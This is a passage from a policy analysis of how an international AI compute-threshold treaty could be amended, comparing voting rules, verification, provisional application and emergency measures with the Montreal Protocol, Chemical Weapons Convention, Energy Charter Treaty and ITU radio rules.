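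If the parties to the invented 60-party treaty had all of this computing power, the United States could block any change alone under the 50 per cent rule, but the other 59 parties together could not. Under the 25 per cent rule, China would need allies with 15 of the remaining 18 percentage points, or nearly everybody except the United States. If blocking took a third of the states, or 20, the United States and China together would need 18 allies.

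A rule weighted by computing power would therefore give one leading state a veto and the other, China, very little blocking power. If the treaty copied the Montreal Protocol, China would also lose its right to opt out, so it could be bound by a limit it had voted against. It would then have good reason not to join, or to leave after losing a vote. To let China block a limit alone, the parties would have to set the blocking threshold at 10 per cent or name both states in the rule.

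### When an opt-out becomes a veto

Critics object that weighting gives a leading state too much power over the others. Under the 50 per cent rule, an American objection would keep the old threshold in place for everyone, including governments that wanted to tighten it. If the treaty named both the United States and China, either could block a tighter threshold, much as either could in the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose.

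Supporters can reply that less cooperation may be lost than it seems. If the United States opted out, China would have a strong incentive to follow, and the new threshold would then apply only to countries that together have less than a fifth of the computing power. Under a veto, at least, no country can opt out of a change once it survives the objection window.

The United States might also choose not to use its veto. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that it could slow its frontier research without losing its advantage over China, because that advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much computing power, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. Under a training threshold, American companies could still run far more copies of their models than Chinese companies could. Even if this is right, the current administration has shown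 no interest in binding limits.

### Votes that depend on chips

Tying votes to computing power also rewards states for building more of it, which is an odd incentive for a safety treaty. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this because it capped the consumption on which voting weight was based. A compute threshold, by contrast, limits the size of a training run but not the number of chips a country can own.

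The weights would change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total computing power grew at that rate, a state that started with 20 per cent of it and bought no chips for a year would drop to 8 per cent, and so would lose votes for holding back.

Supporters may answer that governments and companies already have much stronger reasons to buy chips than votes in a treaty body. That is probably true for most states, but a government just below a blocking threshold might well buy more chips to gain the last few per cent it needs. The parties could also fix the weights at a past date, as the Protocol's parties did when they measured cuts against 1986 levels.

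The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so if weights changed every year, US export policy would affect how many votes China had. Fixed weights would also avoid this problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. China might therefore do better with fixed weights, although its government may not want to sign a document based on the assumption that China will never catch up.

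Weighting votes by the number of notable AI models each country releases would give China more weight than using computing power. The United States released 50 such models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China would therefore have three votes for every five American ones, compared with about one for every seven under computing power. But companies could easily inflate the count by releasing more models, and somebody would have to decide which ones were notable.

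### Whose computing power counts

Even a measure that everyone accepted in principle would need reliable national figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. A country's share also depends on the unit used. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

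Smuggling makes the Chinese figure especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, the total could be between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Beijing would have to declare smuggled chips to get votes for them, which would help American officials find the smugglers.

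Trade records would not settle the matter. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chips that report their own location might eventually help. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly see such methods as a way to enforce export controls, but their cost and practicality are still in question.

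A chip's location does not settle which country should get the vote. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services. If a Chinese company rents chips that an American company keeps in Malaysia, all three countries have some claim to them. Counting chips by owner would probably raise the American share further, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

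These disputes matter less if the rule has only one or two high thresholds. The United States is far above 50 per cent on any of these estimates, and China would probably be below 15 per cent even at the top of the smuggling range. Naming the two states in the treaty would avoid the count, though the names might look out of date in ten years.

### States that bear the risk

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). A dangerous model could harm people in any of those countries, yet in the twelve-state example the ten small states cannot block an amendment under either rule based on computing power.

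The 1990 ozone formula is a partial answer. It gives states outside the leading group their own veto, which suited developing countries in the ozone talks because they needed protection against cuts they could not afford. Countries exposed to AI risks may instead want tighter limits that a leading state opposes, and a veto does not help them get those.

Another part of the 1987 text would help them more. A cut halving CFC consumption was to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. An earlier negotiating draft, published by UNEP, had set the consumption threshold at half of the global total, so the negotiators made the cut harder to cancel by raising it.

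An AI treaty with scheduled cuts could add the same kind of test, weighted by computing power. In the twelve-state treaty, cancelling a cut would take eight states that together hold two-thirds of the computing power. State A could block a cancellation alone but would need seven other states to pass one. In the 60-party treaty, the United States would meet the computing-power test alone but would need the votes of 39 other governments if all 60 parties voted.

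The leading states would then give up the veto that was supposed to attract them. A compromise might let scheduled cuts go ahead under this rule and require both leading states to agree to any cut beyond the schedule. A deadlock between them would stop only the extra cuts.

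## Can verification work if parties follow different rules? Evidence from the Chemical Weapons Convention

When a party opts out of a change, inspectors have two sets of rules to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem. A party can object to a change in the treaty's lists of chemicals, but the objection only sends the change to a vote, and the result binds every party. The parties first changed the lists this way after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, and the change took 600 days.

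### How Article XV changes the lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides two procedures. A formal amendment can change any part of the treaty, but it needs a special conference at which a majority of all the parties votes in favour and nobody votes against. Every government that voted in favour must then ratify it. The simplified procedure covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and all changes to the chemical lists must use it:

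1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it on to the other parties.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate what the change would mean for the treaty.
3. The Executive Council, on which 41 governments sit, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the proposal.
4. The parties have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it stands.
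5. If even one party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.
6. The Director-General notifies the parties of the decision. An approved change takes effect for all of them 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

The procedure takes about 360 days if nobody objects. The four periods add up to 420 days, but the Council has counted its 90 days from the arrival of the proposal, so they include the Director-General's 60-day evaluation. The 420 days given earlier for this convention count that evaluation twice. If AI methods improved tenfold a year, they would improve almost tenfold during a 360-day procedure, so a tenfold cut in a compute threshold would roughly restore the original limit on the day it took effect, but would fall short if the procedure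 took 420 days.

The simplified procedure excludes some of the most sensitive verification rules. These include Part X of the Verification Annex, on challenge inspections, in which one party demands a short-notice inspection of a site in another party's territory. They also include definitions that apply only to challenge inspections and two sections of the annex on confidentiality, which cover the handling of secret information and the protection of sensitive sites during inspections. Changing any of these rules requires a formal amendment, which a single negative vote can defeat.

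An AI treaty could make a similar distinction. Governments might let a technical body update the list of chips that companies must register, but they would probably want a veto over any new right for inspectors to enter data centres or read a company's training code.

### Why neither weapons treaty has individual opt-outs

The 1996 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has almost the same simplified procedure, including the time limits and the referral to a conference after one objection. The procedure covers the list of monitoring stations and the measurements used to screen out natural events such as earthquakes, but not the rules for on-site inspections. The treaty is not in force, so its parties have never used the procedure.

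According to an article-by-article analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty's rules for formal amendments avoid a "two-tiered" regime, in which a change binds some parties but not others. The same concern applies to the technical lists. All parties rely on one network of monitoring stations, so a state that refused a change to it would leave a gap in everyone's data.

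Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be weaker if parties followed different rules. When one party transfers a chemical on Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, to another party, both must report it. If the sender had accepted the chemical's listing but the recipient had not, inspectors would have no second report to check against the sender's.

### The novichok additions

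Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia survived the Salisbury novichok attack of 4 March 2018. Dawn Sturgess was exposed to the same agent in nearby Amesbury on 30 June and later died. Her partner, Charlie Rowley, survived with lasting damage to his health, according to ITV News' *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019).

Governments began discussing a change to the lists within weeks. Guatemala raised the idea on 4 April, and on 18 April Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft a change. But Kelle explains that the governments asking for a change did not fully understand that a party had to make a formal proposal first. No party made one until October, 226 days after the attack.

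The official dates in the table come mainly from the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) and the Conference decisions reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

| Date | Event | Days since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals | 0 |
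| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes adding five | 44 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the joint proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes down the Russian proposal | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first result and Burundi to the second | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and a modified Russian one | 407 |
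| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | Both changes take effect | 600 |

At the January meeting, Russia disassociated itself from the Council's consensus but did not block it. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, Russia's ambassador, Shulgin (2019), called the joint proposal too narrow and politically motivated, and said that Russia had already sent the OPCW's scientific advisers more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds. Shulgin also doubted the existence of one of the joint proposal's example chemicals, which had a molecular mass of 657, compared with 224 for the substance found in Salisbury. Russia wanted the Council to consider the two proposals together, but the request failed on procedural grounds.

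The Council rejected the Russian proposal largely because OPCW staff had concluded that one of its five groups of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In the legal dispute that followed, Russia argued in its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) that the Council had only declined to recommend adoption, which was not the same as recommending rejection. If so, the 90-day objection window should never have opened, and the proposal would have been stuck, because the treaty offers no route to the Conference without a recommendation. Burundi's objection brought the proposal to the Conference anyway. The Conference later recorded the objection as one to the "contents" of the staff's letter, which avoided saying who was right. An AI treaty should state what happens if its council fails to make a recommendation.

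Russia objected to the joint proposal 85 days after the Council's recommendation, near the end of the objection period. The four governments held talks over the summer. Costanzi and Koblentz, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, urged Russia to withdraw the disputed group, and in September Russia submitted a modified proposal without it. The Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus.

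### What one objection cost

Without the objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019. The objection therefore delayed it by about 240 days. If progress were tenfold a year, a compute threshold would loosen about 4.5-fold in that time.

Nearly all the delay came from waiting for the Conference's yearly session. If the treaty had required a special session within 30 days of an objection, the process would have taken about 400 days. But governments would have had much less time to negotiate, and the talks improved the result. The final list includes chemicals that the joint proposal had left out. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) shows that it also includes the example Shulgin had questioned, now with an entry in the standard chemical registry.

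The parties made the additions through the simplified procedure, so they could take effect without any government ratifying them. Canfil incorrectly describes them as a burdensome formal amendment that needed the agreement of novichok's inventors. Russia's agreement was politically useful but not legally necessary, because two-thirds of the governments voting could have adopted the joint proposal over its opposition.

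This is only one case, and the lists had not changed in the 23 years before it. The change was also fairly easy for Russia to accept, because Russia denied having a novichok programme and the convention's general-purpose criterion already banned the chemicals as weapons. A state with a leading AI industry would give up far more by accepting a lower compute threshold.

### What inspectors gain from a common list

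OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explained what governments had to report once the novichok agents were on the list. From 7 June 2020, parties had to report any transfer of these agents between them. If a state had an undeclared laboratory that already worked with the agents, it had to declare the laboratory by 2 October 2020 for the work to continue in 2021. Inspectors would then visit as soon as possible. States had to declare new laboratories at least 180 days before work began.

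If inspectors later found undeclared work at a declared site, they would record it and ask the government to correct its declaration. For work done in 2020, the inspection file would stay open until the government did so.

If Russia had been able to opt out, using a novichok agent as a weapon would still have been illegal, but Russian laboratories would have had no duty to declare their work with the newly listed chemicals. An undeclared laboratory would then have been evidence of a breach in the Netherlands but not in Russia.

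Even when a rule binds every party on the same date, some countries' laws may not include it until later. Canada co-sponsored the joint proposal, but the Canada Treaty Series lists the changes as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021, eight months after the OPCW's date.

Nuclear inspections show that some differences in rules are manageable. The IAEA inspects states with and without an Additional Protocol. It can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in a state with the protocol is in peaceful use, but for a state without one, it concludes this only about the material the state declared. Other governments therefore know how much confidence to place in each result. But nearly all these states have accepted the same underlying ban on nuclear weapons. The protocol changes only how thoroughly inspectors can check compliance, whereas an AI opt-out could change what a state is banned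 from doing.

### One leading state under a higher compute threshold

Suppose the invented 60-party treaty sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the parties vote to lower it to 10²⁴. The United States opts out, while China and the other 58 parties accept. The problems would be much the same if China opted out instead.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is now a violation in France but legal in Texas. In France, inspectors can demand proof that no run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but in Texas only that none exceeded 10²⁵. The different limits also affect which data centres they need to examine closely. The table assumes that H100s run at full speed, that inspectors visit every 90 days, and that companies cannot secretly carry a run over from one visit to the next.

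| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit for a training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Smallest cluster that could break the limit between visits | About 130 H100s | About 1,290 H100s |
| Time a 1,000-chip cluster needs to reach the limit | 12 days | 116 days |

Inspectors would need detailed records of training runs from a 1,000-chip cluster in France. They would have no reason to request them from an equally large cluster in Texas, because it could not exceed the American limit between visits. But in that time it could complete a run of nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost eight times the French limit.

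*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad AI safety goals into concrete claims that inspectors can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, with mechanisms that vary in maturity. Under a common threshold, inspectors would check one simple claim, that no company in any member state has trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The American opt-out replaces this with two weaker claims, one for the United States and one for the other member states.

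The loss is greater if inspections reveal as little as possible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes systems in which the parties define narrow claims to check and keep everything else confidential. Rivals may accept inspections only on those terms. But China could not learn from a confidential proof that an American run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP whether the run had used 2 × 10²³ or 9 × 10²⁴.

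Other governments would also find it harder to tell whether a new model was evidence of a violation. Under the common threshold, a model that had clearly taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would show that someone inside or outside the treaty had exceeded the limit. After the opt-out, a company in any member state could say it had obtained the model from the United States, and inspectors would need American records to check.

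Methods for tracking chips would help only partly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) groups the methods that governments could introduce within about a year by whether they check a chip's location, its user or its use. The paper is about American export controls but suggests that the methods could also help monitor international agreements. If countries had different thresholds, checks on location and users would work as before, but checks on use would not, because the same training run could be prohibited in one country and permitted in another.

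Searching from outside for hidden data centres would not solve this either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis showing that facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, though smaller ones may be detectable too. A facility of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. Detection also cannot show whether a known American data centre is training models for a company bound by the lower threshold.

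If the United States opted out, it would still have to accept some inspections and prove that it was respecting the old threshold.

### How evasion could move across the border

A company in France could avoid the lower threshold by renting chips in Texas. Its engineers could work from Paris and download the finished model. French inspectors would find no illegal training run because none had taken place in France.

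The company could also split the training between countries. It might train a model in France with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit, and send it to Texas for another 4 × 10²⁴. Both stages would be legal where they took place, but training the finished model would have taken almost five times as much computation as the French limit allows.

The treaty could close the first loophole by applying each state's threshold to its companies wherever they train models. A company might then set up an American subsidiary or pay an independent American firm to do the training. A broader rule would ban companies in the 59 accepting states from using any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That would close both loopholes, but it would also ban many American products, and customs officers could not enforce it at the border because models can be sent electronically.

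Either rule would require knowing how much computation was used to train models in the United States. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. A public objection would make evasion even easier to plan, because every company could see which country had the looser rule.

Drafters could reduce the damage by separating the limit from the duty to keep records. The United States could opt out of the 10²⁴ threshold but would still have to report every run above it, including who paid for the run and where the model went. Inspectors could then trace a model back to Texas and tell whether a French company had ordered it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment, including taps on a data centre's network links, that might collect such evidence without requiring each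 side to trust the other's chips. The same equipment could check either threshold.

This arrangement would give the other parties better information, but it would not remove the American advantage. American companies might also object to reporting runs that are legal at home, especially if the reports revealed their customers.

### Which rules can differ between parties

Uneven rules are tolerable only if one state's information is useful without the same information from the others. A report about an accident at an American data centre is valuable even if China does not publish similar reports, but a count of the world's AI chips is much less useful if a major owner does not report all of its chips.

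Suppose the parties add a new kind of AI chip to the treaty's register and one state opts out. A supplier reports sending that state the equivalent of 3,000 H100s in these chips, but the state does not have to say what happened to them. They may be in ordinary use there, or somebody may have moved them to a hidden site in another member state. Together, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about four days. The opt-out would therefore weaken inspections even in countries that had accepted the change.

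Parties also need to use the same units. If they decided that a certain chip should count as four H100s instead of two, a state that kept the old figure would report a data centre with 10,000 of these chips as 20,000 H100-equivalents, while a state that adopted the new one would report an identical data centre as 40,000.

| Rule | Can parties follow different versions? | Main effect of an opt-out |
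|---|---|---|
| Extra incident reports | Yes | Other parties learn less, but the remaining reports are still useful |
| Safety tests before release | Usually | Results are harder to compare, though other states can repeat the tests on models they can access |
| Inspection equipment | For a limited time | Inspectors can be less confident about one state |
| Records of large training runs | No | Inspectors cannot trace models that cross borders |
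| Chip registers and units | No | National figures no longer add up |
| Lists of banned research | Not between leading AI states | Companies can move projects to the state with the looser list |
| Compute thresholds | Not between leading AI states | Training moves across the border, and the state that opted out may gain a lead |

Differences in rules matter less when the state that opts out has few chips and no AI developers. But foreign companies could build data centres there to take advantage of the looser rule. The treaty could therefore allow such a state to opt out only while its total computing power stayed below a set amount.

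### Using the chemical weapons procedure for AI

The Article XV procedure would suit rules on training records, chip registers and units well. Routine updates would pass if no government objected, a worried government could force a debate, and inspectors would still have one set of figures to check. These rules would also burden governments less than a lower threshold, though a state might resist revealing where its most advanced chips are.

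Compute thresholds are a harder case. If a leading AI state could be outvoted and had no right to opt out, it might leave the treaty, and inspectors would then lose all access to its data centres. If it could opt out and did, inspectors would keep some access but could no longer check it against a common limit.

The 360-day timetable is also too slow for a threshold revised in response to new evidence. Article XV lets the Council or the Conference shorten the final 180 days, but the parties did not do this for novichok. If an AI treaty cut that period to 30 days and kept the other deadlines, an unopposed change would take about 210 days. To reach the target of about 110 days, the treaty would also need a much shorter review or a shorter objection window, which would give governments less time to notice a mistake.

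## Can provisional and emergency measures bridge the delay?

An unopposed change under the chemical weapons procedure takes about 360 days, mostly for review and waiting. Governments can keep those steps and still act sooner. One way is provisional application, in which states apply a treaty or amendment before it formally enters into force. Another is an emergency measure, a rule that takes effect at once and lapses after a limited time unless the parties confirm it.

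### How provisional application works

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The article is short, so the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, filled in the details in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). The guide has no legal force of its own, though the UN General Assembly brought it to governments' attention in *Resolution 76/113* (2021).

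States can begin provisional application when they sign, on a fixed date, when they notify the depositary, or through a decision of a conference. A conference decision would suit an AI annex, because the parties would already be meeting to vote on the change. A state can also offer to apply a treaty on its own initiative. According to the commission's longer edition, *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021), the other states must then expressly accept the offer. States have been less strict in practice; for example, when Syria declared it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, the other parties simply did not object.

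Despite its name, provisional application is binding unless the states agree otherwise. A state that breaks a provisional duty is responsible for the breach under international law.

Provisional application is easy to end. It stops when the treaty or amendment enters into force for the state, or when the state announces that it does not intend to join. The International Law Commission chose not to recommend a standard notice period, so a state can sometimes leave on the day its notice arrives. Under an AI treaty without a notice period, a government could give notice and let a company start a prohibited training run the same day.

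### When national law gets in the way

A state that has agreed to provisional application cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking the rule. But states can agree beforehand that the rule applies only as far as national law allows. The commission's example is the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy.

Such a clause can be hard to interpret. Russia applied that treaty provisionally until 2009, as OpenExp's *Modernisation of the Energy Charter Treaty* notes, and never ratified it. When former shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company, sought damages from Russia under the treaty, arbitrators and judges disagreed about whether the clause requires a state to check each duty against its laws and apply those that do not conflict, or frees a state from the whole treaty if its law does not permit provisional application at all.

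For an AI threshold, the difference could decide whether a limit exists. Suppose a country's constitution lets only its parliament restrict private companies. On the first reading, its government would still have to report large training runs and admit inspectors, if existing law allowed that. On the second, it might have no duties until parliament voted. Drafters could avoid this dispute by requiring each government to list, when it joins, the duties it cannot apply provisionally, so that the other parties know about the gaps before an amendment is proposed.

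### The Energy Charter Treaty's reform

The parties to the Energy Charter Treaty used provisional application on a large scale when they adopted amendments narrowing investor protection on 3 December 2024. An amendment to the treaty normally takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratify it, and it then binds only those that have ratified. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Completion of the Modernisation of the ECT* (2024) explains that the parties agreed to provisional application so that the changes would apply sooner.

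Under the Energy Charter Conference's *Entry into Force and Provisional Application of Amendments* (2024), each party would apply the amendments provisionally from 3 September 2025, as far as its constitution and laws allowed, unless it declined before 3 March that year. Neither a party that declined nor its investors could claim the benefits of the amendments. A party applying the amendments could later stop on 60 days' notice by stating that it would not ratify them.

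Ten of the 40 remaining parties declined provisional application: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania and Switzerland. The Netherlands, which was already leaving the treaty, also declined. The list comes from Steptoe's *Energy Charter Treaty 2.0* (2025), a law firm's guide for investors. The guide adds that Romania announced on 16 September that its national law did not permit provisional application. By then the amendments had supposedly applied to Romania for 13 days.

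According to IISD's *Several States Not Provisionally applying ECT Reform* (2025), several of the governments that declined had negotiated the reform for years and voted for it. Declining also had a disadvantage for EU members, because it could delay the end of the treaty's protection for their existing fossil fuel investments by up to five years. That protection ends ten years after the reform starts to apply, and by the end of 2040 at the latest. For a member that applied the reform provisionally, it would end in September 2035. Domestic procedure is therefore a more likely reason for declining than dislike of the reform, although only Romania's explanation is clear.

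Treating silence as agreement still achieved a lot, since 30 parties were due to start applying amendments that few of them could have ratified in nine months. But Romania's late discovery suggests that some of them may not have changed how they treated investors. Six of the 30 have since left the treaty or started to leave. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) records Romania's notice of 22 May 2026, and CAN Europe, a network of climate campaigners, lists Bulgaria, Iceland, Ireland, Moldova and Sweden as also leaving or having left during the year.

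The reform was fast compared with ratification, but the 274 days between adoption and provisional application are longer than the six months an ordinary change takes under the ozone convention's opt-out rule. At tenfold progress a year, a compute threshold would become 5.6 times looser in that time.

The conference changed one annex without ratification. Two sections that exclude certain fuels from protection entered into force for every party on 3 September 2025, and no party had the right to decline them. Provisional application helps most when a change would otherwise wait for parliaments or for an objection window to close, so an AI treaty whose conference could change its annex directly would need it less.

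### Radio rules that apply before consent

The International Telecommunication Union, or ITU, is the UN agency that looks after the Radio Regulations, the treaty rules on radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Its constitution combines provisional application with silence as consent:

1. A conference adopts revised rules and sets a date for them to enter into force. Formally, they bind only the states that have notified their consent by then.
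2. A state that has signed the revision but not yet notified its consent applies the rules provisionally from the same date, unless it opposed this when it signed.
3. If that state still has not announced a decision 36 months later, it counts as having consented.

This arrangement does not cover governments that do not sign, but most do sign. SatNews (2023) reported 151 signatures for the revision that a conference in Dubai adopted in December 2023.

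The conference can also apply urgent parts of a revision early. The Dubai revision entered into force on 1 January 2025, but ITU's *Resolution 99 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023) provisionally applied paragraphs from three appendices starting on 16 December 2023, more than a year earlier. The waiting periods in the opt-out treaties are all much longer than the wait for these provisional changes.

The slow part of revising the radio rules comes before the vote. ITU (2024) described the revised rules as the result of a four-year process, and the next conference is not until October 2027. Governments also have a reason to cooperate on radio that they may lack on AI, because ignoring the shared frequency plan would risk interference with a country's own services, while ignoring a lower compute threshold might give it a lead.

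### Applying a lower threshold during the objection window

Suppose the invented 60-party treaty keeps its six-month objection window but applies a new threshold provisionally from 30 days after the vote. At tenfold progress a year, the old threshold would become only 1.2 times looser, instead of 3.2 times, before the new one applied. Companies would also have one month instead of six to rush through large training runs under the old threshold.

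A reluctant state could decline provisional application at the vote, as under the radio rules. A state that did not decline then would have to give 60 days' notice before ending provisional application, as under the Energy Charter reform. Parliaments would keep the full six months to decide whether the permanent change should bind their states.

Defenders of explicit consent would still object that companies might cancel projects because of a rule their parliament later rejects. The International Law Commission reprints an example that would worry them. An amendment giving the World Tourism Organization's host country a permanent seat on its executive council had not received enough approvals to enter into force. The organisation's assembly noted this "with regret" and decided to apply the amendment provisionally anyway. The commission warns that provisional application should not replace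 entry into force or bypass domestic procedures.

An end date would answer part of this objection, because without one a provisional arrangement can last for decades. Australia did not end its provisional application of the 1994 Energy Charter Treaty until December 2021, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*. The parties to the treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe agreed in 1996 to apply parts of a new document provisionally, but only from 31 May to 15 December. In the invented treaty, provisional application could end when the objection window closes.

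A fast start cannot make a leading AI state accept the change. The state could decline at the vote, just as it could object later. A fast start also removes a small advantage of the Energy Charter timetable, which gave every government six months between learning who had declined and having to act. That knowledge would be valuable in the two-state example, where each government would accept the threshold only if it trusted the other to do so. A treaty could require the depositary to publish any refusals straight after the vote, and could let the other leading state reconsider during the 30 days.

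### Emergency powers

Provisional application still requires a vote. If researchers discovered a much more efficient training method, developers could use it while governments were arranging a meeting to vote.

International bodies can act within days, but their fastest powers tend to be either non-binding or dependent on political agreement. The World Health Organization's temporary recommendations in a health emergency are only advice. The UN Security Council's 2001 order on terrorist financing bound every member state, but the United States and China can each veto such an order, so the Council could not restrain either of them during an AI emergency.

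Proposals for AI treaties have started to include stronger powers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty in which a network of government AI safety institutes audits models above a compute threshold and can pause their development if the risks are unacceptable. This would work well against a dangerous model at a known company, but less well against a new method that lets anybody build a similar model below the threshold, because the institutes would not be auditing those developers. The thirty-day power in the draft by Scher and colleagues covers that case by letting one official change the threshold.

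### A model emergency clause for AI

The clause below is a sketch for the invented treaty. Its numbers are choices that negotiators could change.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety institute shows that a new method lets developers reach a banned ability within the current limits, and the ordinary procedure would be too slow |
| Who decides | Five of seven experts on a standing panel of the technical body, within 72 hours, with no government veto |
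| What they may order | A compute threshold up to ten times lower, a pause on new training runs above it, and the preservation of records |
| What they may not order | The shutdown of models already in public use, the seizure of chips, or new rights for inspectors |
| First period | 14 days |
| Second period | Until day 60, if an institute in another country repeats the result |
| Confirmation | Two-thirds of the parties voting, by day 60 |
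| Final end date | Day 240, or earlier if an ordinary amendment replaces the order |

The panel can lower the threshold without describing the new method in public. If it published a ban on the method, every developer would learn what to try. Western governments once kept quiet about novichok for a similar reason.

The excluded powers are those that would do lasting damage if the panel were wrong. A company can restart a paused training run, but customers who depend on a model cannot easily recover from its sudden shutdown.

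The emergency order's final expiry date has to leave time for a permanent rule to take effect. An unopposed amendment under the chemical weapons procedure would take about 210 days if its last step were shortened. If the technical body had to file its proposal by day 30, the amendment could take effect on day 240, just as the order ended. An order that lapsed after 30 or 60 days and could not be confirmed would leave no order in force for most of that wait.

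### False alarms

Tests of AI models are a weak basis for emergency measures. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's wording can change the results considerably. They also cite Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

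A trial like that would take far longer than 72 hours, so the clause requires more evidence the longer an order lasts. Suppose the technical body receives 20 warnings a year, of which two are real, and uses a test that catches 90 per cent of real dangers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless cases. If one positive result were enough for an order, the body would issue an average of 1.8 justified orders and 1.8 mistaken ones a year, so half the orders would be false alarms.

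If each mistaken order lasted 60 days, companies would lose 108 days a year to them. With a second, independent test by day 14, only 0.18 mistaken orders a year would continue to day 60, and the total would fall to about 33 days. But the second test would also wrongly end one in ten of the justified orders.

These figures assume that the two institutes make mistakes independently. If both used the same questions, the second would often repeat the first one's error, so the clause should require the second institute to use a different test as well as be in a different country. Requiring institutes from two countries would also make it harder for a government to stage an alarm to delay a rival's company.

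Developers would want a way to end an order early. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Miotti and Wasil to make developers provide evidence that their models are safe, so that regulators would not have to prove danger. If that rule applied from day 14, when there is some evidence of danger, a company could resume training once the panel accepted its evidence. A single weak test would be enough to stop companies that had no time to prepare a defence if the rule applied from the first day.

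### Repeated renewal

If the panel could reissue orders whenever they expired, it could lower the threshold permanently without the parties' agreement. The clause would therefore allow one order for each discovery. For a year after that order ended, the panel could issue another about the same method only if it had new evidence and two-thirds of the parties voting approved in advance.

This limit creates a risk that the old threshold would return if the parties confirmed an order but had no replacement ready by day 240. At tenfold progress a year, ordinary improvements would have made that threshold about 4.5 times looser by then, in addition to the effect of the new method. A government that wanted the old limit back would have an incentive to delay the replacement.

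How easily it could do so depends on the treaty's objection rule. If an objection exempts only the government that makes it, a majority large enough to confirm the order could probably also adopt the amendment. But if objections can block the amendment entirely, one or a few governments could make the order expire for everyone.

### A leading state that refuses

No party could lawfully opt out during the first 60 days. After confirmation, a party could object by letter, as it could to any amendment. A leading AI state might ignore the order before then.

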